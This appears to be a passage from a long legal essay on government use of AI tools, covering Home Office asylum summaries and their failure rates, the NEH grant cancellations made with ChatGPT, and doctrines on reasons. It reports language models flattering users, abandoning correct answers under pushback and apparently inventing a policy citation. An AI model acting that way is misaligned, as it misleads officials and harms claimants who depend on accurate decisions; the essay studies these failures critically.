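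In the trial, technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool, which it took as a sign that the tool had neither helped nor harmed. But caseworkers never saw the rejected summaries, so the result applies to summaries that an expert has already screened. In the live service, caseworkers use summaries that have not been screened this way.

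The designers also left out references showing where in the transcript each statement came from, to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. The lack of references also matters legally, because a reference lets a caseworker check a doubtful sentence in seconds. References would not reveal an omission, however, because there would be no sentence to check.

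The evaluation gives no measured error rate for the search tool. It relies on users' opinions, and 79% of respondents were confident that the answers accurately represented the country notes. A caseworker who has not opened the note is in a weak position to judge their accuracy.

### The checks on live summaries

Home Office specialists have checked some summaries since the April 2026 rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results, which campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 have no stated result. Summaries that fail or that a reviewer flags go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 examined at that stage failed again.

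Of the 203 summaries, 45 failed, or 22.2%. If the 203 were a random sample of all the summaries, the standard error would be √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203), or about 2.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be about twice that, 5.7 points, so the true failure rate would probably lie between 16% and 28%. Excluding the 19 summaries without a result raises the estimate to 24%, and counting all of them as failures would raise it to 32%.

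Counting only the 30 summaries that failed on second review gives 15%, with a range of about 10% to 20%. Open Rights Group calls both 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The numbers support that claim fairly well for 22% but not for 15%, because the bottom of the 15% figure's range nearly reaches 9% and the pilot figure has its own margin of error. The pilot and the live checks may also have measured different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with errors or missing information, while in the live checks a summary fails if reviewers find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency.

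These ranges account only for random sampling error, and it is not known how the Home Office drew the sample. Reviewers may have taken summaries from the first units to send them in, from the early weeks when staff were still reporting faults, or from nationalities they knew well. They may also have looked at summaries that caseworkers had complained about, which would raise the failure rate, but this can't explain much of it. Caseworkers sent only seven reports to the feedback inbox in four months, and even if all seven were in the sample and failed, removing them would leave 38 failures in 196, or 19%.

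Open Rights Group reports that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The total number of summaries is not public, so this figure is an estimate. It divides the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000, the number of cases the Home Office would handle in four months at its average of 17,515 a month. Some of those cases may not have produced a summary, so the true share could be higher. The small share does not make the failure rate unreliable, because precision depends on the number of summaries checked and hardly at all on the total. But it does mean that for nearly every claim, the caseworker is the only person who might notice that the summary is wrong.

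The marking scheme is more worrying than the sample size. Reviewers score five criteria, and one of them, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth found that a low score for relevance cannot by itself make a summary fail, yet whether important facts were left out is almost exactly the question in *Peko-Wallsend*. A reviewer might well fail a summary as useless if it omitted the central part of the claim. But a summary can be consistent with the transcript and give a helpful overview while leaving out the one incident on which the claim depends. The 22% may therefore include summaries with faults that would never affect a decision, and leave out some that would make a decision unlawful.

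There are no live figures for the search tool. Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in August 2026 that testing had stopped.

It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, policy changes and the mix of claims could all have caused these changes, so they do not show that the tools slow decisions down. But the pilot's savings of 23 and 37 minutes have not produced any visible gain for waiting applicants.

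### The argument that the tools are unlawful

In March 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion states that it is based on public information. It is the most detailed application of public law to AI summaries so far, and is more cautious than some of the publicity about it.

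The barristers first set aside the doctrines of fettering and delegation because, as they understand the tools, caseworkers use them as aids and still make the decisions themselves. They add that this could change depending on how caseworkers use the tools in practice.

Because a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture or death, courts examine asylum decisions with particular rigour, and expect the reasons to show that the official took account of "every factor which might tell in favour of an applicant". This makes the test from *Peko-Wallsend* considerably stricter. An asylum caseworker may have to address a detail that would be insubstantial in a planning case.

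In their first argument, they apply *Tameside* to the department's choice to adopt the tools, rather than to a single decision as in the sections above. They argue that before using the tools, the Home Office had to measure how often each one was wrong, assess the effect on decisions, test for bias and consider other ways of saving time. It then had to keep monitoring them. On this argument, the Home Office looks most vulnerable on the search tool, because it published users' opinions instead of an error rate and later stopped testing. It is in a better position on the summarisation tool, because it ran a trial with a comparison group and has checked some live summaries. A court would ask only whether a reasonable department could have thought this enough, though the stakes in asylum cases give the department less latitude.

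The second argument concerns relevant considerations. The caseworker must personally consider the applicant's testimony and the country information, and processing by a tool is not enough. The barristers accept that "no issue would arise" if the caseworker also properly considers all the source material. If the caseworker instead relies on a summary that leaves out something relevant, the decision is likely to be flawed. This is their strongest legal argument, but it only describes a risk, and to win, an applicant would have to show that this happened in their own case.

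The barristers next argue that inaccurate summaries will lead to decisions based on material errors of fact. When they signed the opinion in February, their only evidence was the two doubtful users of the search tool and the 9% of summaries that were faulty in the pilot, which specialists had removed before anyone relied on them. The live failure rate now gives the argument much stronger support.

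The barristers' last public-law argument is about fairness. The Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI on their claims and does not show them the summary. The barristers think applicants have a right to both, especially to see the summary of their own interview, because they are best placed to correct it. Their strongest conclusion is that the failure to inform applicants "is likely to be unlawful". The Home Office could answer with *Bushell*, in which the House of Lords allowed a minister to keep departmental advice from objectors. But that advice was about general methods of forecasting traffic, whereas an interview summary covers one person's account of what happened to them. Illingworth notes that applicants may correct the record of the interview, which makes it odd to withhold a condensed version that the caseworker may read first. On the other hand, caseworkers have always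 made private notes on transcripts, and nobody has suggested that applicants are entitled to correct those. The better argument for disclosure is that the department produces these summaries in a standard form and knows that a significant number of them fail its own checks.

The opinion also covers human rights, data protection and equality law, and assesses the tools against the government's own AI Playbook. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, sums this up by calling the tools "likely unlawful". That goes further than the barristers did, since they consider AI compatible with a lawful asylum decision if there are proper safeguards and a person really decides.

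### The Home Office's answer

The Home Office says that caseworkers decide claims and the tools only assist. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that nobody can use the summarisation tool to decide a claim. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, added that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding, and that quality checks assess whether they have considered every document submitted. The department has said it does not tell applicants about the tool because the summary is an extra aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript.

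If caseworkers read the full transcript, the argument about relevant considerations fails, as the barristers accept. The remaining dispute is about what caseworkers do in practice. Alsherif and Deen object that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the AI's output against the source. That is compatible with what Norris told Parliament, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary. It is harder to assume that caseworkers read the full source when they use the search tool. According to the Home Office evaluation, the tool is designed so that caseworkers need to open the full country note, but its main attraction is that it spares them the search through long notes.

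Illingworth sees a contradiction in the department's case. The 23 minutes saved came from transcript review, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The figures do not quite prove this. The Home Office puts the saving at 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. That is still about a minute a page for a 50-page transcript, enough to read it once at a normal pace. Caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory and oriented them in the claim, and people can read a document faster when they know roughly what it contains.

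But the 49-minute average could combine one caseworker who read every transcript properly with another who read only the summaries. No caseworker interviewed in the pilot thought the summary had influenced a decision, but people are poor judges of such influence, and few would tell their employer that they had skipped the evidence. The Home Office could settle much of this by using its own systems to record whether a caseworker opened the transcript and for how long. Reviewers check each month whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, but they do not examine the summary. A reviewer who sees only a finished decision will find it hard to tell whether the caseworker read the transcript or a good summary of it.

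The risk is also unlikely to be the same for every claim. A long, confused account of repeated detention is harder to summarise than a short one, and a caseworker with a target to meet is most tempted to skip that transcript. Caseworkers may therefore be more likely to leave the transcript unread in claims where the summary omits something important.

### The inspector and the courts

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines how well the Home Office runs the asylum system and reports to the Home Secretary. The barristers suggested in their opinion that the inspector look at the tools, and Open Rights Group repeated the request in October 2026. It reported then that no independent inspection had taken place and that the Home Office planned no independent audit. The inspector's *Current inspections* list does include a report dated 11 November 2026 on the Home Office's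 country information about Bangladesh and Syria. The search tool summarises this kind of material, so errors in it would reach caseworkers through the tool even if the model worked well.

When Open Rights Group published the opinion, it said the opinion opened the way to legal challenges by applicants who believe the Home Office used AI on their claims. The closest known ruling came on 14 July 2026 from the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026), published on the news site Bladi.net, recounts the case. A Moroccan woman sought asylum with her child. She said that she had fled a forced marriage, rape and serious violence, and feared that her husband would kill her. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a July 2021 country policy note on Morocco, according to which she could safely return.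 A first judge relied on the same note and dismissed her appeal.

Nobody in the Upper Tribunal case could find the country policy note (CPIN) cited in the refusal letter. It was not in the public archive, and the Home Office's own country information team could not confirm that it had existed. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports the judge's conclusion that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". He thought that the letter had features consistent with AI-generated text and that the reference might be a hallucination, but he said that this was not proved and did not identify a tool. The policy search tool is supposed to draw on real notes, and a caseworker could equally have used a public chatbot or made the mistake without any AI.

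The judge compared the missing note to false evidence and found a procedural irregularity without needing to know which it was. *Peko-Wallsend* similarly depended on what the minister did not know, not on why his officials had left it out. An invented source is also much easier to detect than an omission, since anyone who tried to open the note would have found it missing, yet this one got past both the Home Office and a judge. The Home Office eventually produced a different, internal note, which it had never given to the tribunal and which did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her situation.

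## What if the model tells the official what they want to hear?

A one-sided answer is harder to catch than the missing policy note in the Moroccan case. Even if every reference leads to a real page of the file, the answer can make an official more confident in a wrong conclusion, because the official's question determined which facts the model selected.

### One file, two prompts

Martin Hale, an invented claimant, receives a housing benefit that falls as his earnings rise. In March he started weekend shifts at a care home, and in August a check against tax records found £2,140 in wages that the agency had not counted. Hale must repay the excess benefit regardless, and an official may also impose a penalty if he acted dishonestly.

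The file contains four pieces of evidence about his honesty. An official could ask a language model "What signs of fraud are there in this file?" or "What signs of honest error are there in this file?" The model might give the following answers.

| Evidence in the file | Answer about fraud | Answer about honest error |
|---|---|---|
| In June he ticked "no change" on a review form | He made a false statement three months into the job | He may have thought the agency already knew |
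| In 2021 he repaid an earlier overpayment, caused by reporting a job late | He knew that he had to report work | He paid the money back promptly |
| He rang the helpline for 11 minutes in his first week at work, and nobody noted what he said | He had an opportunity to declare the job | He probably rang to declare the job |
| His wages went into the account that receives his benefit | Not mentioned | He made no attempt to hide them |

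Neither answer contains a false statement about the file, and neither is clearly sycophantic, since the official asked for a list of one kind and got it. A model is sycophantic when it goes along with something a good adviser would have objected to. If the official writes "Hale hid this job from us, so draft the penalty decision", the model ought to point out that the file doesn't establish that he hid anything, rather than accept the premise and draft the decision. In practice the two problems occur together, because a leading question both narrows the task and reveals the answer the official expects.

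Both lists also omit the most useful step, which is to listen to Hale's helpline call. The agency records these calls, and the eleven-minute recording would probably settle whether he reported the job. Each answer already includes an interpretation of the call, so neither gives the official a reason to listen to it. A better prompt would be "Did Hale know that he had failed to report the job, and what further evidence would help to decide that?"

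### What the model's agreement is worth

Suppose the official starts out thinking it equally likely that Hale was dishonest or mistaken. Suppose also that the model, when asked for signs of fraud, produces a persuasive case against 95% of dishonest claimants and 90% of honest ones, because almost any file contains something suspicious. Even a well-written case should then raise the official's estimate of the probability of dishonesty only from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

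Now suppose that the same model, when asked a neutral question, classifies 80% of dishonest claimants and 20% of honest ones as dishonest. The same calculation gives 80%. All these figures are invented, but in general an adviser's agreement is evidence only to the extent that the adviser agrees more often when the official is right than when the official is wrong.

When a model tends to agree with the official, its disagreement is more informative than its agreement. In the first version, the model fails to make a case against 5% of dishonest claimants and 10% of honest ones, so a failure lowers the probability of dishonesty from 50% to 33%. An official who asks for signs of fraud and gets a hesitant answer should take the hesitation seriously. Asking the same leading question again adds little, since the second answer has the same slant as the first. Human advice has this weakness too, and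 a second opinion is more useful from a colleague who hasn't heard the first one.

### Experiments on agreeable models

Researchers have measured these effects mostly outside government. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025, *SycEval*) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. The models switched to the user's position in 58% of cases. About three quarters of those switches replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but in about 15% of all cases the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. So when a model changes its answer after an official objects, the official can't tell from that alone who was right. The models tested date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

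*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people who answered the same requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than the people did. In two further experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice as better and trusted its source more. An agency that judges a tool by asking its staff whether they find it helpful, as the Home Office partly did in its asylum pilot, may therefore favour a sycophantic one.

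*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports the experiment closest to the Hale file, although its task had nothing to do with law. The 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, with an AI supplying further examples. If someone guesses that the numbers must be even when the rule allows any rising sequence, further sequences of even numbers will fit the guess without revealing the mistake. Participants who saw examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot held people back roughly as much as one instructed to be sycophantic, and it also raised their confidence. The examples were genuine, as are the four facts about Hale, but the way the AI selected them caused the harm.

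In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025) asked models whether the ordinary meaning of a legal text covered particular facts. Changing only the format of the question could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. This is instability rather than sycophancy, but it has a similar consequence. An official who dislikes the first answer can often get another by rephrasing the question, and may sincerely believe that the new wording was just clearer.

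### How officials treat advice

An agreeable answer does less damage if officials read it sceptically. Research on whether they do began with older tools that produced a score or a prediction, and it concentrated on two tendencies. Automation bias is following a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence is following advice that matches one's existing beliefs and discounting advice that does not.

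Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second, 904 participants showed selective adherence by following advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. The researchers ran it soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on parents who received childcare benefits, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

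Later findings are mixed. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission study, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, which is closer to automation bias.

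Selective adherence would make a sycophantic model especially troublesome. An official prone to it has to discount unwelcome advice from an ordinary adviser, and may feel some discomfort in doing so, but has nothing to discount if the model gives only welcome advice. This is an inference from separate findings, because none of these experiments gave officials a sycophantic language model and measured their decisions. The findings on Dutch civil servants also suggest that awareness of a bias may reduce it.

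### The cancelled humanities grants

The fullest judicial account of officials using a chatbot in this way is Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, issued in New York on 7 May 2026. She ruled that the government acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, over a few days in April 2025. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education.

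Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award these grants. The chairperson ordinarily acts on expert reviews and the recommendations of a council of private citizens. After President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), NEH staff rated grants from the Biden years as having a high, medium, low or no connection with DEI and related subjects. On 12 March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects before joining the administration. Before the meeting, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

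Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had found to have no connection with DEI. He testified that he wanted to identify more grants to terminate. For each grant, he pasted a short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters that opened with "Yes" or "No" and then briefly gave the reason. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

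ChatGPT linked a whaling museum's exhibition to DEI because the museum wanted it to be "inclusive". It also linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, and recordings of Boston Pops concerts, which it said would share "valuable cultural heritage". It labelled a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes "#DEI" without explaining the connection. It linked discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences to DEI, but not a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature.

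The prompt explains much of this. Almost any humanities project relates to diversity "at all" if one looks hard enough, and a description of one or two sentences gives a model little else to consider. The required format made matters worse, because a model that must begin with "Yes" or "No" then writes its explanation to fit that answer, although a model that reasons before it answers can partly avoid this. The 120-character limit also left little room to qualify a "Yes", for example by explaining that a project relates to diversity only in the sense that any museum hopes to welcome visitors.

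McMahon also thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". This describes sycophancy, but it was the judge's inference, not a finding about how the model worked. She based it on the known unreliability of such tools and the lack of reasoning in many of the answers. The words "at all" could have produced most of the same answers without any sycophancy, and the model did sometimes answer no. If Fox sent each description in a separate conversation, the model also could not have inferred anything from repeated requests. A simple test would have been to resubmit the descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral question, and count how many answers changed.

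The judgment did not depend on that inference, because Fox's own conduct was enough. He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel. He called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify one case in which he had reviewed an explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant. When lawyers questioned him about particular answers, he defended them. For example, he agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the 1870s, was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". Because the model tended to agree with its user and Fox had already made up his mind, the match between its answers and his view was not evidence that either was right.

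### The chairman who did not decide

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the spreadsheets containing Fox's explanations but testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT. He also testified that he did not think AI was suitable for choosing which grants to end. When lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that several made no sense. He said the explanation for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps mischaracterised the grant.

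McDonald had noticed some of these problems at the time. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the stated reason showed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". The judge did not accept this, because the documents contradicted it and McDonald could not explain why only some grants had survived. She found that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf".

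This resembles acting under dictation, except that the dictation came from DOGE rather than the chatbot. ChatGPT's explanations made the lists look as if someone had assessed each grant. Short, confident explanations are harder to challenge than a bare list of cancellations, particularly for a reader who doesn't know where the explanations came from. McDonald could question only the ones that were obviously weak.

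In its defence, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the test and adopted the answers. She held that once the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She added that Fox had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. An agency remains responsible for a criterion even if it leaves a model to define it.

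### What the court decided, and what it left open

The judgment rests on three grounds. First, the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they penalised grant holders for views that officials linked to DEI and for perceived ties to the Biden administration. Second, they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because officials chose which grants to cancel based on race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. Third, DOGE had no statutory authority to choose or cancel NEH grants. McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations but did not order it to pay the money.

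The court did not decide whether the use of ChatGPT was arbitrary and capricious, the usual complaint against a badly reasoned decision by an American agency, although the plaintiffs had argued this under the Administrative Procedure Act. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary of the litigation, records that in an interim ruling in July 2025 the same judge, McMahon, thought an argument under the Act would probably succeed, but only so far as it depended on the First Amendment violation. By the time of the final judgment, two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether an ordinary federal court could hear such claims about cancelled grants. The plaintiffs could get the same relief on their other grounds, so she left the claim under the Act undecided.

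Some accounts of the case also contain factual errors. In the Associated Press report *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, Collins (2026) gives the three grounds accurately but wrongly states that McDonald sent the termination letters. Ascher (2026) writes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. The judgment puts the number cancelled as DEI at 1,057, and some of those labels came from the NEH's own staff. The other grants were cancelled because they dated from the Biden years.

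The government appealed to the federal appeals court in New York on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was ongoing in late August. The court may decide the appeal on jurisdiction or on DOGE's authority without discussing the chatbot.

Even if the judgment survives, it offers limited help with ordinary cases. Suppose the NEH's chairperson had personally asked ChatGPT "Does this project duplicate existing work at all?" and ended every grant that received a yes. The right person would have made the decision, and the test would not have favoured a viewpoint or a race, but the answers could have been just as poor. A challenger would then naturally bring the claim that the court left undecided.

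### Which doctrine catches a milder case?

Suppose the official in Martin Hale's case asks the model only for signs of fraud, reads the answer, looks briefly at the file and imposes a penalty. The official has the power to do so, no manager has ordered it, and nobody has discriminated. Three grounds of review might still apply.

Predetermination means deciding a case before considering it, with a mind closed to argument. Courts distinguish it from predisposition, which is a leaning that the official would still abandon for a good reason. In *National Assembly for Wales v Condron* (2006), the day before a planning committee met, the politician who chaired it told an objector to an opencast mine that he was "going to go with the inspector's report". The Court of Appeal still upheld the decision to allow the mine, because a fair-minded observer who knew all the circumstances would have taken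 the remark as a leaning. In *R (Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council* (2008), a council approved a seafront development shortly before an election, and its ruling group had supported the scheme. The same court upheld the approval because it found no real evidence that the councillors had closed their minds.

The High Court of Australia took a similar approach in *Minister for Immigration v Jia Legeng* (2001), where an immigration minister had criticised a man's case on the radio before cancelling his visa. The court said that prejudgment requires a mind so committed to a conclusion that no evidence or argument could change it. American law requires an "unalterably closed mind" in rulemaking, so prejudgment is hard for a challenger to prove in all three legal systems.

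One leading prompt will rarely meet these tests. People ask for the case against a claimant for good reasons, including to test it, and the official may have gone on to ask for the other side. However, *Condron* and *Lewis* concerned elected politicians, whom voters expect to have opinions. A caseworker judging whether someone was dishonest has less excuse for starting with an answer. A sequence of prompts would be much better evidence than one. If the official first asked a neutral question, received an answer in Hale's favour and then rephrased the question until the model produced a finding of fraud, a court could fairly conclude that nothing was going to change the official's mind. Prompts can also leave a record, whereas a human adviser who guesses what the boss wants may not. Ascher notes that DOGE's blunt exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually direct evidence of motive.

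The rule against irrelevant considerations applies to what the model adds. Suppose the model lists, as a suspicious sign, that care workers often fail to declare weekend shifts. That generalisation about other people proves nothing about what Hale knew. If it materially influenced the penalty, the decision is open to challenge. DOGE's test was an extreme example, because Congress had expressly told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, and officials treated that quality as a reason to cancel grants. But the rule does not cover the typical one-sided answer, in which the facts are all relevant but poorly selected.

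Inadequate inquiry is the ground that best fits Hale's case. *Tameside* requires an official to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to answer it. The statutory question is whether Hale was dishonest, so an official who asks only "What signs of fraud are there?" has arguably failed the first requirement. The unheard recording of Hale's telephone call bears on the second. In *Minister for Immigration v SZIAI* (2009), the High Court of Australia accepted that failing to make an obvious inquiry about a critical fact, when the answer is easy to obtain, could sometimes make a decision unlawful. Failing to listen to the recording is a very clear example. Hale would have to show that the recording existed, that it mattered and that no reasonable official would have decided without it, but he would not have to prove anything about the official's state of mind or show that the model was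 sycophantic.

That last requirement is demanding, and in many files nothing as important as Hale's call is missing. The law has also never protected people from an official who becomes too confident after consulting an agreeable colleague. So if the official reads everything, listens to the recording, finds it inconclusive and imposes the penalty, none of the three doctrines is likely to help Hale, even if the model's agreement made the official surer than the evidence justified.

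Hale's position is stronger if the agency wrote the question. Suppose it gives staff a button labelled "Find fraud indicators" and no equivalent for honest error. Every official who presses it gets the same kind of one-sided list, even those who began with no view. A claimant could then argue that the agency's design made the inquiry inadequate in every case, and support this by asking the model the opposite question about the same files.

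## Can reasons drafted by an AI count as the official's reasons?

An official who has decided to penalise Martin Hale still has to tell him why, and a language model can write the explanation in seconds. It may be clearer than anything the official would have written, but it may not reflect the official's thinking. In the leading cases on reasons, courts largely assumed that it did, because until recently the person who signed a decision, or a colleague, had to write the explanation.

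### What courts expect of reasons

In 2002 a planning inspector allowed Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, to keep the mobile home where she had long lived without permission on protected Green Belt land. She was seriously ill and had no other site. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, partly because it wanted "a much fuller analysis", but the House of Lords restored it in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Lord Brown wrote that not everyone would have agreed with the inspector, "but there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector". He said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can understand why the official decided as they did and what they concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". Reasons can be brief and need not mention every relevant consideration. A challenge succeeds only if inadequate reasons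 have substantially prejudiced the person complaining.

Canadian courts require more. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' employees. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held this unreasonable because the registrar had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity. Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker's reasons must justify the outcome to the person affected. It is not enough that somebody could justify it. Daly, in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, quotes a judge's account that courts used to begin with the outcome and look back at the reasons, but now start with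 the reasons and ask whether they justify the outcome. The registrar had written little and had relied on an analyst's report, so the Court examined the analyst's reasoning. Canadian law therefore already accepts that an official's reasons can be in someone else's words.

In the United States, the standard comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it expected carmakers to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary, since the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must "articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action". Pasquale reads "articulate" as a sign that the Court expected thought as well as a rationale.

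*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) also requires the explanation to be the agency's own. Managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, refused to let them benefit. It relied on court decisions about the duties of company managers, but the Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers offered a better ground, its experience of such reorganisations, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the commission had not itself adopted. The commission then reached the same result on that ground, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

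### Justifying a decision and reporting it

Reasons justify an outcome by showing that the facts and the law support it, and they also report how the official reached it. Officials who write their own reasons usually do both, and judges seldom need to separate the two. A model can write a justification for almost any outcome without any information about how the official reached it.

Ruth Calder's refusal letter shows the difference between justifying a decision and reporting how it was reached. The official was already leaning towards refusal when the model supplied the argument that the diary kept by Calder's sister deserved little weight because the sister had no medical training. A court applying *Porter* might well find the letter adequate, since it is clear and deals with the main issue. The letter may succeed as a justification, but it misreports the official's reasoning, because the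 official never assessed the diary on that basis.

A false account of the official's reasons can do harm even when the refusal is defensible. Canada's Federal Court took roughly the opposite view in *Haghshenas*, a 2023 visa case, when it treated the reasonableness of the decision, not the use of AI, as decisive. But Calder will act on the letter. She may persuade her neurologist to confirm what the diary records and apply again, only to lose for the original reason, which nobody told her. Lord Brown said that reasons should help disappointed developers assess their chances of getting some other permission, and a false account defeats that purpose however well it is argued. It can also hide an unlawful decision, for example if the official treated the 200-metre limit as absolute but the letter discusses the policy's exceptions.

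Courts already protect the reporting function against explanations that come too late. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a homeless family because it was not satisfied that they had suffered harassment in their previous home. After the family went to court, a housing officer said that they could reasonably have stayed there even if the harassment was real. The Court of Appeal would not let the council substitute that reason, much as the US Supreme Court had refused to let an agency's decision stand on new grounds in *Chenery*.

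Calder's letter falls outside both rulings because the official signed it before anyone challenged the decision. The model wrote its explanation after the official had made up their mind but before the law treats the decision as made. *Ermakov* even gives officials an awkward incentive to claim the model's paragraph as their own. An official who admits that the sister's training played no part in the refusal, and gives the true reason, may lose the case because the reasons have changed.

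American courts can also reject a pretext, an explanation that officials have made up to hide their real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's claim that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Regulatory Review compares AI with pretext, since both involve a gap between stated and actual reasons. But proving pretext takes strong evidence, and it suggests concealment, while a tired caseworker who signs a plausible letter may have nothing to conceal.

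### Judges who copied one side's argument

The closest precedents concern judges. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a father and son disputed trading losses of more than €2 million. The trial judge took the Word file of the other side's closing argument, edited it and issued it as his judgment. The Crinions showed that 94% of the judgment came from their opponent's barrister. Their lawyers argued that nobody could know whether the judge had considered the case independently, so "what matters is the impression that the judgment gives", according to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*.

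UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) explains that the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal because the judge had added just enough of his own to suggest that he had engaged with the defence. Lord Justice Underhill called the method "thoroughly bad practice". Sir Stephen Sedley thought that adopting the winner's argument wholesale overlooked what was arguably the main function of a reasoned judgment, which is to explain to the losing party why they lost.

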